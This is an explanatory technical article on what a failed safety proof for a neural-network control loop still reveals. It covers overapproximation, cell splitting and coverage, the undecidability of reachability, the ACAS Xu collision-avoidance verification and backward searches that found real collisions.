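# What to do when a neural-network control loop cannot be proved safe: the partial information a failed verification still gives

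## What a failed safety proof leaves undecided

A control loop is a physical system, which engineers often call the plant, together with a controller that repeatedly reads the system's state and sends it a command. The state is the list of numbers that describe the system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. In a neural-network control loop, the controller contains a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that a training program has tuned on examples or by trial and error. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists uses including road vehicles, aircraft collision avoidance, robots and the heating of buildings.

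*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, describes a standard test problem involving adaptive cruise control. Every tenth of a second, the network takes in the car's speed, the distance to the car ahead, the difference between their speeds and two settings, and outputs an acceleration. The car ahead suddenly brakes. The task is to prove that for the next five seconds the gap never falls below a fixed margin plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its own speed. The proof has to cover every start with the lead car between positions 90 and 110, the following car between 10 and 11, and both speeds within a small range. Simulations alone can't prove this, because any number of them would leave infinitely many starts untested.

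Reachability analysis works with sets of states instead of single runs. The reachable set contains every state the loop can reach from the given starting states within the given time. The unsafe set contains the failure states, which for the cruise control are those where the gap is too short. If the two sets share no states, the loop is safe under the model, but the proof may not apply to the car if the model's equations misdescribe the brakes. Computing the reachable set exactly is usually impractical, as Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan note in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023). Verification tools therefore compute an overapproximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and usually some states the loop can never reach. These extra states make a failed proof hard to interpret, because they may be the only ones that overlap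 the unsafe set.

### Why the test works in one direction only

A loop small enough to work out by hand shows the difficulty. Its state is a single number x. The network computes a command u, and the plant adds it, so that the next state is x + u. The network is

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2),

where ReLU, the "rectified linear unit" from which engineers build many networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Starts lie anywhere in [0, 4], and a next state above 1.5 is unsafe.

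If the starting state x is 2 or less, the command cancels it and the next state is 0. If x is above 2, the command is −2 and the next state is x − 2. The true reachable set after one step is therefore [0, 2], and the unsafe starting states are exactly those above 3.5.

Real networks have too many units to inspect this way. The crudest automatic substitute is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with the lowest and highest values it could take. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 4 and ReLU(x − 2) is between 0 and 2, so the command is between −4 and 2 and the next state is between −4 and 6. The interval [−4, 6] contains the true set [0, 2], but it also overlaps the unsafe region, so the proof fails.

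If the limit were 5 instead of 1.5, the loop would be safe, since no next state exceeds 2, yet [−4, 6] would still overlap the unsafe region. That would be a false alarm, an apparent violation caused only by the coarseness of the overapproximation. With the limit at 1.5 the danger is real, but the overlap alone can't show which case holds. The computed set contains every reachable state, so the loop is safe if that set doesn't overlap the unsafe region. An overlap is inconclusive because the shared states may all be unreachable. *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (2008) likewise concludes that overapproximating methods in general can verify safety but can't conclusively disprove it. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes a practical consequence, that tighter sets make a check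 less likely to fail on a system that meets its specification.

Two findings do prove the loop unsafe. The first is that the whole computed set lies inside the unsafe set at some instant. The system must be somewhere in the computed set at that instant, so every start leads to failure. The second is a counterexample, a specific start that violates the requirement. In the small loop, x = 4 is a counterexample because the command is −2 and the next state is 2, which is above 1.5.

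When a plant obeys differential equations, even a counterexample needs checking, because a simulator only approximates the motion and a narrow violation could be a numerical error. Sasaki and colleagues report that two of the competition tools, CORA and JuliaReach, therefore recheck a suspect run with set-based analysis. Another approach is to compute a second, inner set that contains only states the system can certainly reach. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) refines both sets until the outer one avoids the unsafe set or the inner one intersects it, but its procedure is for linear systems. Such inner sets are much rarer for nonlinear plants under neural control. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Katz and colleagues found only one existing tool to compare theirs with,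 and it worked backwards from a target.

Disturbances such as gusts or sensor noise make "leads to failure" ambiguous. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish states that *may* reach a given set, under at least one disturbance, from states that *must* reach it under every disturbance. A safety proof has to rule out starting states that may reach failure, so a counterexample consists of a starting state and a disturbance. The small loop has no disturbances, so the two kinds of state are the same.

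### Where the extra states come from

In the small loop, the excess begins inside the network. The true command stays within [−2, 0], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 2], three times as wide, because it allows one ReLU term to be at its lowest value while the other is at its highest. Most current tools bound the network with straight lines instead. If a ReLU's input can range from a negative value l to a positive value h, the upper line runs from 0 at l to h at h, and the area between this line and the ReLU curve is error. Everett explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) that the lines become looser as the range of inputs widens. Mixed-integer programming can give exact answers for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete, and solving times are often prohibitive for networks of a reasonable size.

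To prove that some quantity F(x) is positive on a box of states, the verifier α,β-CROWN constructs a linear function a·x + b that lies below F everywhere on the box (Li, Zhong and colleagues, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026). The minimum of this function is easy to compute, because it occurs where each coordinate with a positive coefficient is at its lower end and each coordinate with a negative coefficient is at its upper end. If the minimum is above zero, F is positive on the whole box; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

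Bounding each term with lines helps a great deal in the small loop. On [0, 4], the first term, ReLU(x), equals x, and the second, ReLU(x − 2), lies between 0 and x/2. The next state therefore also lies between 0 and x/2. Over all starts, this gives [0, 2], which is the true reachable set. It still overlaps the unsafe region because some starts lead to unsafe states.

The physical equations are another source of excess, though not in the small loop, where the plant only does addition. In a common model of a car, position changes at a rate equal to speed times the cosine of the heading, and both factors are uncertain. Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019), replace such equations with polynomials plus a bound on the remainder. Akinwande and colleagues enclose the graph of each nonlinear function in flat-sided shapes that an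 optimisation program can handle. Both enclosures are sound but include states that the true equations exclude.

Even perfect bounds on the network and the plant can give a poor result if the analysis loses track of which command goes with which state. In the small loop, the exact range of commands is [−2, 0] and the range of starting states is [0, 4]. Adding them gives [−2, 4], which is still three times as wide as the true range. The system could reach 4 only by starting at 4 and receiving the command 0, but at 4 the network always returns −2. Jafarpour and colleagues observe that feeding the full range of outputs into the plant amounts to treating the controller as an adversary, free to pick the worst command for each state, so the analysis leaves out the benefit of the controller's reactions.

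The same loss can occur within a single formula whenever a variable appears in it more than once. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov call this the dependency problem in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026). They wanted to prove that neighbouring trajectories draw together, which holds if a certain expression is never positive. For one choice of input ranges, the standard form of the expression gave [−5.75, 1.5], which is inconclusive because it includes positive values. When they changed the order of the multiplications, the algebraically equal result gave [−5, 0] for the same inputs, which proves that the expression is never positive over those ranges.

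These errors all compound, because each step's computed set becomes the next step's starting set. In the small loop, every true state after the first step lies in [0, 2], so every true state after the second is exactly 0 and the loop has settled. Interval arithmetic starts the second step from [−4, 6], puts the command in [−6, 4] and ends with [−10, 10], doubling the width of the computed set to 20.

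Verification tools can limit the error that builds up over time by carrying formulas instead of ranges, so that each later state remains an approximate function of the starting state. Wang and colleagues sort existing tools by this criterion. Tools that pass on only ranges can reuse well-engineered components and often do well on simple cases, but they accumulate large errors when the plant is nonlinear or the starting set is large. Tools that pass on functions can often handle larger starting sets and longer horizons, but their polynomials require heavy computation. Akinwande and colleagues take a related approach and solve for several steps at once instead of drawing a new box around the states after each step.

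### A question that no algorithm settles in general

More computing power will not eventually settle every failed safety proof. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024), Schilling and Zimmermann consider a loop made up of a ReLU network and a plant, with a set of starting states and a set of target states, each described by linear inequalities. The target set can be the unsafe set. They prove that it is undecidable whether the loop can reach a target from at least one start when the number of steps is unlimited, which means that no algorithm answers this question correctly in every case.

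The proof uses a control loop to simulate a two-counter machine, one of the simplest devices that can run any program. The machine has a list of instructions, a marker for the current line and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. Mathematicians have long known that no algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it will ever stop. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that carries out one instruction each time it runs, with three inputs and three outputs for the line marker and the two counters. The network's output becomes the plant's next state. The loop then reaches a state with the marker on the final line exactly when the machine stops, so no algorithm can tell for every such loop whether it will reach a given set of states.

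The problem stays undecidable even with whole-number weights, six hidden layers (the layers between input and output), a single starting state and a target that only requires one output to equal a fixed number. A second construction needs only one hidden layer but more inputs and outputs. The plant in these constructions has no complicated physics that could cause the undecidability.

For plants that switch between a finite number of linear rules, and some others, Schilling and Zimmermann give a procedure that checks one step, then two, then three, and so on. It eventually finds a failure if the loop can fail, but runs forever if the loop is safe. Any correct verifier must leave some safe loops in this class unproved. If a correct verifier could prove them all, running it alongside this procedure would decide whether any given loop in the class is safe, which is an undecidable problem.

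Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem depends on the unlimited number of steps. With a fixed number of steps, a ReLU network and a piecewise-linear plant, the exact reachable set is a finite collection of flat-sided bodies that a computer can in principle calculate. The small loop is one such case. Many practical problems also fix a horizon, such as the cruise control's five seconds, but their plants are often nonlinear, and then an exact set is generally unavailable. When a proof over a fixed horizon fails, the cause is more likely to be the coarseness of the sets and the computation needed to refine them than the theorem.

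### What the analysis can still establish

The single verdict on [0, 4] covers starting states that lead to quite different outcomes. The usual next step is to divide the starting set into cells and analyse each one separately, because a verdict on a small cell is more specific and the bounds over it are tighter. Plain interval arithmetic gives the following results for the small loop.

| Starts | Computed next states | True next states | Result |
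|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 4] | [−4, 6] | [0, 2] | undecided |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | 0 | proved safe |
| [1, 2] | [−1, 1] | 0 | proved safe |
| [2, 3] | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] | undecided |
| [3, 4] | [0, 3] | [1, 2] | undecided |
| [2, 2.5] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | proved safe |
| [2.5, 3] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] | proved safe |
| [3, 3.5] | [0.5, 2] | [1, 1.5] | undecided, though safe |
| [3.5, 4] | [1, 2.5] | [1.5, 2] | contains the counterexample x = 4 |
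| [3.8, 4] | [1.6, 2.2] | [1.8, 2] | proved unsafe throughout |

With four unit cells, we can prove every start in [0, 2] safe, and halving the other two cells extends the proof to [0, 3]. A *proved cell* is one whose overapproximation does not touch the unsafe set, so every start in it is safe under the model. All other cells are *unproved*, for different reasons. In [3.5, 4], the start x = 4 fails, but the start 3.5 leads to exactly 1.5 and is safe, so no method, however precise, could give one verdict for the whole cell. The cell [3.8, 4] is *proved unsafe*, because even the lowest computed next state, 1.6, is above the limit. The cell [3, 3.5] is *undecided*. Every start in it is safe, so no search can find a counterexample, but interval arithmetic is too coarse to prove the cell safe. Li and colleagues' verification program returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and Everett writes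 "yes", "no" and "unsure".

Cutting the cells further shrinks the undecided part but does not remove it. For a cell of width w that starts at some a of 2 or more, the computed set runs from a − 2 − w to a − 2 + 2w, which extends past the true set by w at each end. A cell that ends exactly at 3.5 therefore has a computed upper end of 1.5 + w, which is over the limit however small w is. With cells an eighth of a unit wide, the undecided strip runs from 3.375 to 3.75, and each further halving of the cells halves the strip's width. Carrying the formula x − 2 for the next state through the computation would settle [3, 3.5] without more cutting, because x − 2 is at most 1.5 there.

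In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), Zhou and Tripakis use a different kind of proof, which checks that the system can never leave a chosen set of states. Their algorithm splits that set until it has proved every piece or found a piece from which every state escapes. They warn that this algorithm, too, may never stop splitting, although it always finished in their case studies.

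The computation needed for splitting rises steeply with the number of state variables. Halving one variable's range produces two cells, but halving every range in a twelve-variable drone model produces 4,096, and halving them all again produces nearly 17 million. Graphics processors help, and Li and colleagues report handling tens of thousands of cells at once. Splitting only the cells where it is useful also helps. Everett describes a method that first runs random samples through the network, then stops splitting any cell whose computed outputs already lie within the range the samples span.

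A map of cells can be summarized by its coverage, the share of the starting set's volume that lies in proved cells. In the small loop, coverage is 50% with unit cells and 75% after the halving, while the true share of safe starts is 87.5%. Analysts have reached about 90% coverage this way for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Coverage is not a probability of safety. If the small loop nearly always started around 3.9, it would nearly always fail, but its coverage would still be 75%.

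If the analysis keeps the later state as a function of the start, one can read the safe starts directly from that function, without cutting the starting range into cells. With the linear bounds above, the next state is at most x/2, which stays within the limit of 1.5 for every x up to 3. This single calculation over [0, 4] proves the same range safe as the two rounds of cells did. Kochdumper and colleagues do this for nonlinear systems. In one example, the reachable set of a two-variable oscillator broke a linear limit after one second, and they divided the starting box into states that certainly respect the limit and states that might violate it. The same function also shows which start looks worst, which is a good place to look for a counterexample. On a twelve-variable quadrotor, finding a violating run this way took 0.13 seconds, against an average of 10.4 seconds for a random search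 method.

The calculation can also run backwards from the unsafe set to find the starting states that may lead there. In the small loop, these are the states above 3.5. A coarse backward analysis might return every state above 3, which would still prove that starting at 3 or below is safe. Akinwande and colleagues run most of the steps forwards and the last few backwards, then check that the two resulting sets do not overlap.

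Engineers often want a range more than a map: the largest set of starts that can be proved safe in one piece. Kochdumper and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem and look for the largest starting box that still respects the limit. In the small loop, this means finding the largest b for which the proof for [0, b] succeeds. Interval arithmetic without any cutting reaches b = 1.5. Linear bounds reach 3.5, the true maximum, although the same method applied to [0, 4] proved safety only for starts up to 3. Over the smaller set [0, 3.5], the upper line flattens from x/2 to 3x/7, so it reaches 1.5 only at x = 3.5.

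## An aircraft collision-avoidance system proved safe from 90% of its starting states

ACAS Xu tracks another aircraft near a drone and advises the drone how to turn. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) tried to prove that a neural-network version of ACAS Xu never lets the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. The proof succeeded for only about 90% of starting states, so their main result is a map of those states.

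The original ACAS Xu looks up its advice in tables that take more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older onboard computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, which take about 3 megabytes in total, to imitate the tables. Under aviation standards, engineers normally write a full requirement for each component and check the component against it. Clavière and colleagues argue that this rarely works for a neural network, because training examples specify the right output only at individual points. They instead checked the whole control loop against the single requirement that the aircraft do not collide.

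### The encounter and its assumptions

Engineers call the drone the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. Once a second, the controller receives the distance between them, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and both speeds. A network turns these five numbers into a score for each of five commands, and the controller issues the command with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means fly straight, "weak left" and "weak right" mean turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" mean turn at 3 degrees per second.

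The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous commands and nine intervals of time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units. Clavière and colleagues assume that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so the time left is always zero and only five of the networks run.

An encounter begins when the intruder crosses a circle of radius 8,000 feet around the ownship, the assumed range of the drone's sensors. The most recent command at that moment is "clear of conflict". The unsafe set is a smaller circle, 500 feet in radius. The encounter ends safely when the intruder leaves the large circle, and the analysis allows 20 seconds for this.

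The ownship flies at a constant 700 feet per second, and the intruder holds its course at a constant 600. In the model, the networks receive exact measurements and the ownship can change its turn rate instantly. The model does include one realistic delay, which is that each command takes effect one second after the state it was computed from.

Because the speeds are fixed, the starting states differ only in where on the circle the intruder appears and which way it is heading. Clavière and colleagues include every heading that points into the circle, a range of 180 degrees at each position.

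### From one cell to a verdict

The analysis divides the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the range of headings into 316 slices of 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees), giving 629 × 316 = 198,764 cells. Some division is unavoidable because the analysis works with boxes, and a single box around the whole circle would also contain its centre, where the aircraft have already collided.

For each cell, the algorithm starts with a box of states and the command "clear of conflict", then advances in one-second steps. In each step, it first encloses the motion of the aircraft using DynIBEX, a program for validated simulation, which is numerical integration with a guaranteed bound on its own error. DynIBEX produces one box that contains every position the aircraft could pass through during an interval and a tighter box for the end of the interval. The algorithm compares the larger box with the 500-foot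 circle, so it doesn't miss collisions between time points, and continues from the tighter one. Clavière and colleagues divide each second into ten intervals because a single box for the whole second would include many positions that the aircraft never occupy.

The second task is to determine which commands the network could choose. Interval arithmetic converts the box of positions into ranges for the distance and the angles. A tool called ReluVal then carries these ranges through the network, using linear formulas in the inputs as well as plain intervals, and returns a range for each of the five scores. The algorithm has to follow every command whose score could be the lowest. If "clear of conflict" scores between 1 and 3, "weak left" between 2 and 4, and the other three above 5, it has to follow the first two.

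The analysis copies the box for each possible command. This limits the precision lost by pairing every state with every command, but the number of copies can grow at each step. With five commands and 20 steps, one cell could in the worst case produce 5²⁰ branches, or about 95 trillion.

The algorithm therefore keeps at most five boxes at each step. When there are more, it finds the two boxes with the same command whose centres are closest, replaces them with the smallest box that contains both, and repeats this until five remain. Boxes with different commands can't merge, and there are five commands, so five is the lowest limit that always works. The result is still an overapproximation, but each merger adds states that neither original box contained. With this limit, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

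### Splitting the cells that fail

When a cell fails, the algorithm halves its box in each of the three starting coordinates (two for position and one for heading) and analyses the eight pieces separately. If any of these fail, it splits them in the same way, and then it stops splitting. One original cell can therefore become as many as 64 pieces, and the whole starting set 12.7 million.

Coverage counts each piece by its size:

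c = (100 / K₀) × (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/64)

Here K₀ is the number of original cells, 198,764, and n₀, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of boxes proved safe after zero, one and two splits. Suppose a cell fails, and the algorithm splits it into eight pieces and proves six of them safe. It then splits the other two into 16 smaller pieces and proves ten of those safe. The cell contributes 6/8 + 10/64 = 0.906 of a cell to the total.

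The formula measures boxes, which don't exactly match the sets of starting states inside them. The circle is so large that an 80-foot arc of it is almost straight, and the arc runs between opposite corners of its box. When the box is halved in both position coordinates, the arc lies almost entirely in two of the four quarters. The other two contain hardly any real starting states, but the formula gives them equal weight. This probably has little effect on the total, since neighbouring states tend to behave alike.

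The computation took about 12 days on a machine with two 12-core processors, and coverage was 90.3%. Coverage was lowest, at around 75%, where the intruder came from the front left or front right, and ranged from 85% to 100% elsewhere. The analysis also took longest in the low-coverage regions, at about 50,000 seconds for each 500-foot stretch of the circle, compared with about 1,000 seconds or less in other places.

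### Does low coverage mean danger?

Clavière and colleagues read this pattern as a sign of possible weak spots in the controller. They think it suggests that the most critical encounters occur when the intruder approaches from one side rather than from directly ahead. They propose using the map to generate new training data and to decide when to switch to a more robust controller.

An unproved cell may, however, contain no dangerous starting states. The long computing times add little evidence of danger, because they result largely from the failed proofs. A cell that the algorithm proves at once needs one analysis, while a cell that it never proves needs 1 + 8 + 64 = 73.

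A cell can also go unproved because a safe encounter is too slow. The algorithm counts a cell as proved only if all the computed states stay out of the 500-foot circle and have left the 8,000-foot circle within the 20 seconds.

Slow encounters are common in this starting set. If neither aircraft turns, the intruder crosses the large circle in a straight line as seen from the ownship, at a speed that depends on the angle between their headings. In a head-on encounter, the relative speed is 1,300 feet per second, so crossing the full 16,000-foot diameter takes only 12 seconds. The relative speed is only about 506 feet per second if the intruder's heading is 45 degrees to the left of the ownship's. If that intruder appears almost level with the ownship on its right, 87 degrees from straight ahead, it passes 4,000 feet from the ownship, eight times the collision distance, and takes 27 seconds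 to leave the circle. If the controller correctly does nothing, the algorithm cannot prove this start safe, however finely it divides the starting set.

By the same geometry, about 12% of all starting states would lead to encounters longer than 20 seconds if neither aircraft turned. None of these states has the intruder directly ahead or behind. When the intruder starts 60 degrees to either side of straight ahead, about 24% of the possible headings lead to such encounters. This is close to the unproved share in the front-left and front-right regions, where the reported coverage is around 75%. The match may be partly luck, because the ownship's turns shorten some encounters and lengthen others. Still, the time limit alone could account for much of the unproved 9.7%. A longer horizon would test this, although the overapproximation would also have more time to grow.

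Coarse bounds are another possible cause, and later work partly supports this. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, analysed the same five networks with star sets, flat-sided bodies that follow the true shape of a set more closely than boxes do. They cite the 75% figure as a limit of the earlier method and report proofs for all ten of their own test cases, seven of which have the intruder approaching from the side. But these cases differ from the earlier problem. The aircraft start much farther apart, at 43,736 feet or more, each case fixes the speeds and headings exactly, and the controller acts every two seconds. Their main algorithm also checks only the separation between the aircraft and does not require the encounter to end. The results show that some side approaches can be verified, but they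 don't prove the safety of any of the cells that Clavière and colleagues left open.

Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues later compared the tools in *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques* (2022). They describe the overapproximation in SAMBA, which implements their own approach, as less precise than that in NNV, one of the two star-set tools that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used. At least one of the tools they tested solved 97.3% of 225 verification problems from three case studies, including ACAS Xu. They attribute a problem's difficulty to the length of the horizon, which state variables are uncertain, and whether the system would fail if the controller did nothing. An intruder on a slow collision course from the side is a hard case because the horizon is long and the aircraft would collide if the controller did nothing.

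None of this rules out real danger. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found collisions under similarly idealised assumptions. Those encounters begin more than 60,760 feet apart and cover a range of speeds, so they don't show whether any cell on the 8,000-foot circle is unsafe.

Clavière and colleagues also suggest that the controller behaves alike in mirrored situations, and that this can help build trust in it, because the map shows roughly the same coverage and computing time on the left and right and the collision problem itself is symmetrical. This evidence is indirect, since two mirrored cells can both count as proved while the ownship escapes to the right in both. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found the same networks to be lopsided. When the ownship was catching up with a slower aircraft ahead, it turned right from starting positions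 between about 2,000 feet left of the intruder's track and 5,000 feet right of it, and turned left only from farther left. The rough symmetry of the coverage map shows only that the two sides are about equally hard to verify.

### Why 90.3% is not a chance of safety

Coverage gives equal weight to equal volumes of the starting set, but real encounters are not spread evenly over it. In about 30% of the set, the intruder starts behind the ownship and is too slow to catch up, so the distance between the aircraft is already growing. The controller has to do almost nothing to keep the aircraft apart from these starts, yet they count fully towards coverage. If the algorithm proved all of them safe, then about one in seven of the remaining starts, where the aircraft do approach each other, is unproved.

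The starting set leaves out some real encounters. For example, it excludes an intruder directly ahead and flying the same way, because the intruder's heading points out of the circle, even though the ownship would close on it at 100 feet per second.

Air traffic rules could further change how often each starting state occurs. As Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note, aircraft travelling in opposite directions usually fly at least 1,000 feet apart in altitude, so two aircraft at the same altitude tend to be going roughly the same way. In every encounter that lasts more than 20 seconds on straight courses, the two aircraft's headings are within about 75 degrees of each other. If drones follow the same pattern, their encounters will fall in the unproved part of the map more often than its volume suggests.

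The true chance of a safe outcome could also be well above 90.3%, because the unproved starts may all be safe. Coverage doesn't measure how often each kind of encounter occurs or how many of the unproved starts lead to a collision, and an analyst would need to know both to calculate that chance.

Aviation safety targets are set per flight hour, not as a share of starting states. Clavière and colleagues cite the requirement that a catastrophic failure have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone has one encounter of this kind in 10,000 flight hours and that encounters are spread evenly over the starting set. With 9.7% of starts unproved, the proof alone would limit collisions only to about one in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the target. Meeting the target by proof alone would require the proved cells to include 99.999%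 of encounters. Even then, the figure would leave out sensor errors, intruders that turn and every other departure from the model.

### Choosing better splits

The 12 days of computing went largely into cells that the algorithm always split into eight. Clavière and colleagues suggest finding the variable that most influences the outcome and halving only that one. Each split then makes two pieces instead of eight, so a limit of 64 pieces per cell would allow six successive halvings of that variable, whereas the fixed scheme halves each variable only twice. They also suggest borrowing from computational fluid dynamics, where engineers routinely make a mesh finer in some places than in others.

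Another approach is to use the way a proof fails to choose which cells to split. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) worked on a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. They wanted to prove that the car always reaches the top. If the computed next states of a cell overlap the cell, the analysis can't rule out that the car stays there forever, so they split such cells until the overlap disappeared and left the others alone. The final grid had 341,523 cells, densest at low speeds, at the bottom of the valley and on a stretch of slope where the engine barely overcomes gravity.

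A tool can also split the starting set during the run, only where necessary. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used two tools, NNV, which needs the set partitioned in advance, and nnenum, which splits a set when the network could give more than one command for it. NNV took an average of 140,819 seconds (about 39 hours) per test case, and nnenum took 172 seconds. The tools also calculate the aircraft's motion differently, so splitting during the run explains only part of this gap.

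All of these methods depend on correct bookkeeping. If a program loses a piece while splitting a cell, it may declare the cell safe without checking all of it, and if pieces overlap, a coverage figure counts some starting states twice. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, examined this bookkeeping in VERAPAK, a tool that checks neural networks alone, without a plant. VERAPAK keeps a queue of undecided input boxes. It searches each box for counterexamples, passes it to a verifier and splits it if the answer is still unknown, usually starting with the widest dimension.

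Davis and colleagues modeled the splitting procedure in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs about the code. They proved the three properties that a coverage calculation depends on: cutting a box into d parts along each of M dimensions gives exactly dᴹ smaller boxes, their volumes add up to the volume of the original, and they overlap only at their edges. For example, a 10-by-8 box cut into four along each side becomes 16 boxes that fill it exactly.

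They also proved that the splitting must end, because a computer stores numbers with limited precision and eventually no number is left between the two ends of an interval. In exact arithmetic the splitting might never end, since a box that straddles the border between safe and unsafe inputs can stay undecided however small it gets. The bound from this proof is far too large to help in practice. Halving an interval of width 1 down to the smallest step they consider, 2⁻¹⁴⁹, takes 149 rounds and could produce about 7 × 10⁴⁴ pieces. In a real run, a time limit or a maximum depth, such as the two splits allowed for ACAS Xu, will stop the process long before that.

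The proof covers the Dafny model, which uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK runs in Python with rounded ones. Davis and colleagues compare the two with automatically generated tests, which can reveal a mismatch but can't rule one out. They also assume that the verifier attached to the splitting procedure gives correct answers. For a control loop, one would also have to assume that the enclosures of the aircraft's motion and the merging of boxes at every step are correct, because the proof doesn't cover them.

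## Finding out whether an unproved start can really lead to a collision

To learn whether an unproved cell is dangerous, engineers have to search for a collision that starts there. Clavière and colleagues suggested adding such a search to their ACAS Xu analysis, which had left about a tenth of the starting states unproved. Bak and Tran later searched the same networks, hoping to prove the system safe across its whole range of speeds, but they found collisions within a minute.

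### Working backwards from a collision

The search starts from the collision states and works backward, one second at a time, to the states the aircraft could have come from. Only the relative position of the two aircraft affects the controller, so Bak and Tran place the intruder at a fixed point, flying due east, and vary everything else. They divide the collision states into pieces according to the ownship's position and heading, both speeds, the last command, and whether the aircraft are level or still closing in altitude. Their coarsest grid, with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 pieces.

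Suppose the last command for one piece was "strong right". While an aircraft turns at a constant rate, one matrix maps its position and velocity to their values a second later, and the inverse matrix maps them back. The algorithm can therefore compute exactly which states lead to the piece under that command.

The algorithm has to remove any of those earlier states in which the network would have issued a different command. To make this possible, Bak and Tran change the controller slightly by rounding the state to a grid before calculating the network's inputs, so the network issues a single command for each grid cell. The algorithm runs the network once per cell and keeps only the cells where the output is "strong right". It does this for each of the five networks that could have been active, since the choice of network depends on the previous command.

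If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, where encounters begin, the algorithm has found a path from a permitted start to a collision. Otherwise it keeps stepping back from the remaining cells until it finds such a path or runs out of earlier states.

The small loop from the first section shows the effect of rounding. With cells one unit wide, the network receives only 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, and its commands are −0.5, −1.5, −2 and −2. A start ends above 1.5 only if it is above 2 under the first command, above 3 under the second, or above 3.5 under the other two. The first command applies only in [0, 1] and the second only in [1, 2], so neither can lead there. That leaves only the starts above 3.5, which are exactly the dangerous ones. However, the rounded loop can move differently from the original. From 0.9, the original moves to 0 and the rounded one to 0.4.

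A path found in the rounded system is therefore only a candidate. Bak and Tran take a point near the middle of the unsafe starts and simulate the original networks from there. If the aircraft miss each other, they make the grid finer and search again, and they can begin with the regions that looked unsafe. They prove that the process ends either with a real collision or with a proof that the rounded system is safe. If a small ball of starts leads to collisions through the same sequence of commands, those collisions fill a region with some volume. Once the grid is fine enough, one of its pieces fits inside that region, and every start traced back from that piece lies in the ball.

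### The collisions that the search found

Bak and Tran describe four collisions in detail, all confirmed with the original networks. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the measurements are exact and the ownship obeys each command at once.

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Altitude | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | level | 58 seconds | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to get clear |
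| 114 | 1,100 | level | 61 seconds | The ownship turned back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | closing | 75 seconds | The ownship kept turning right until the collision |
| 111 | 390 | level | 159 seconds | The command jumped from weak left to strong right late in the encounter |

The second case is the most troubling, because the controller caused the collision. The intruder was approaching from behind, and the ownship was already moving away from its path. Based on the geometry of the starting state, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight. Instead, the controller began a right turn when they were about 54,500 feet apart, and they came within 254 feet of each other. Developers often evaluate collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near collisions in many simulated encounters with and without the system. Bak and Tran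 point out that a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Some of these traces also suggest repairs. In the first, a longer operating range would let the ownship turn earlier, though the networks would probably need retraining. In the fourth, the command jumps when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and the measured angle switches from −180 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft have hardly moved. Bak and Tran think this jump in the network's input probably causes the collision.

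Because most of the collisions involved a slow ownship, they then restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, the search checked 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe at those speeds. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found the third collision in the table.

The proof for fast ownships has a gap, because the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle between checks, in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that slightly enlarging the sets could extend the method to continuous time. The gap doesn't affect the collisions they found, since two aircraft within 500 feet of each other at a check have collided under the definition.

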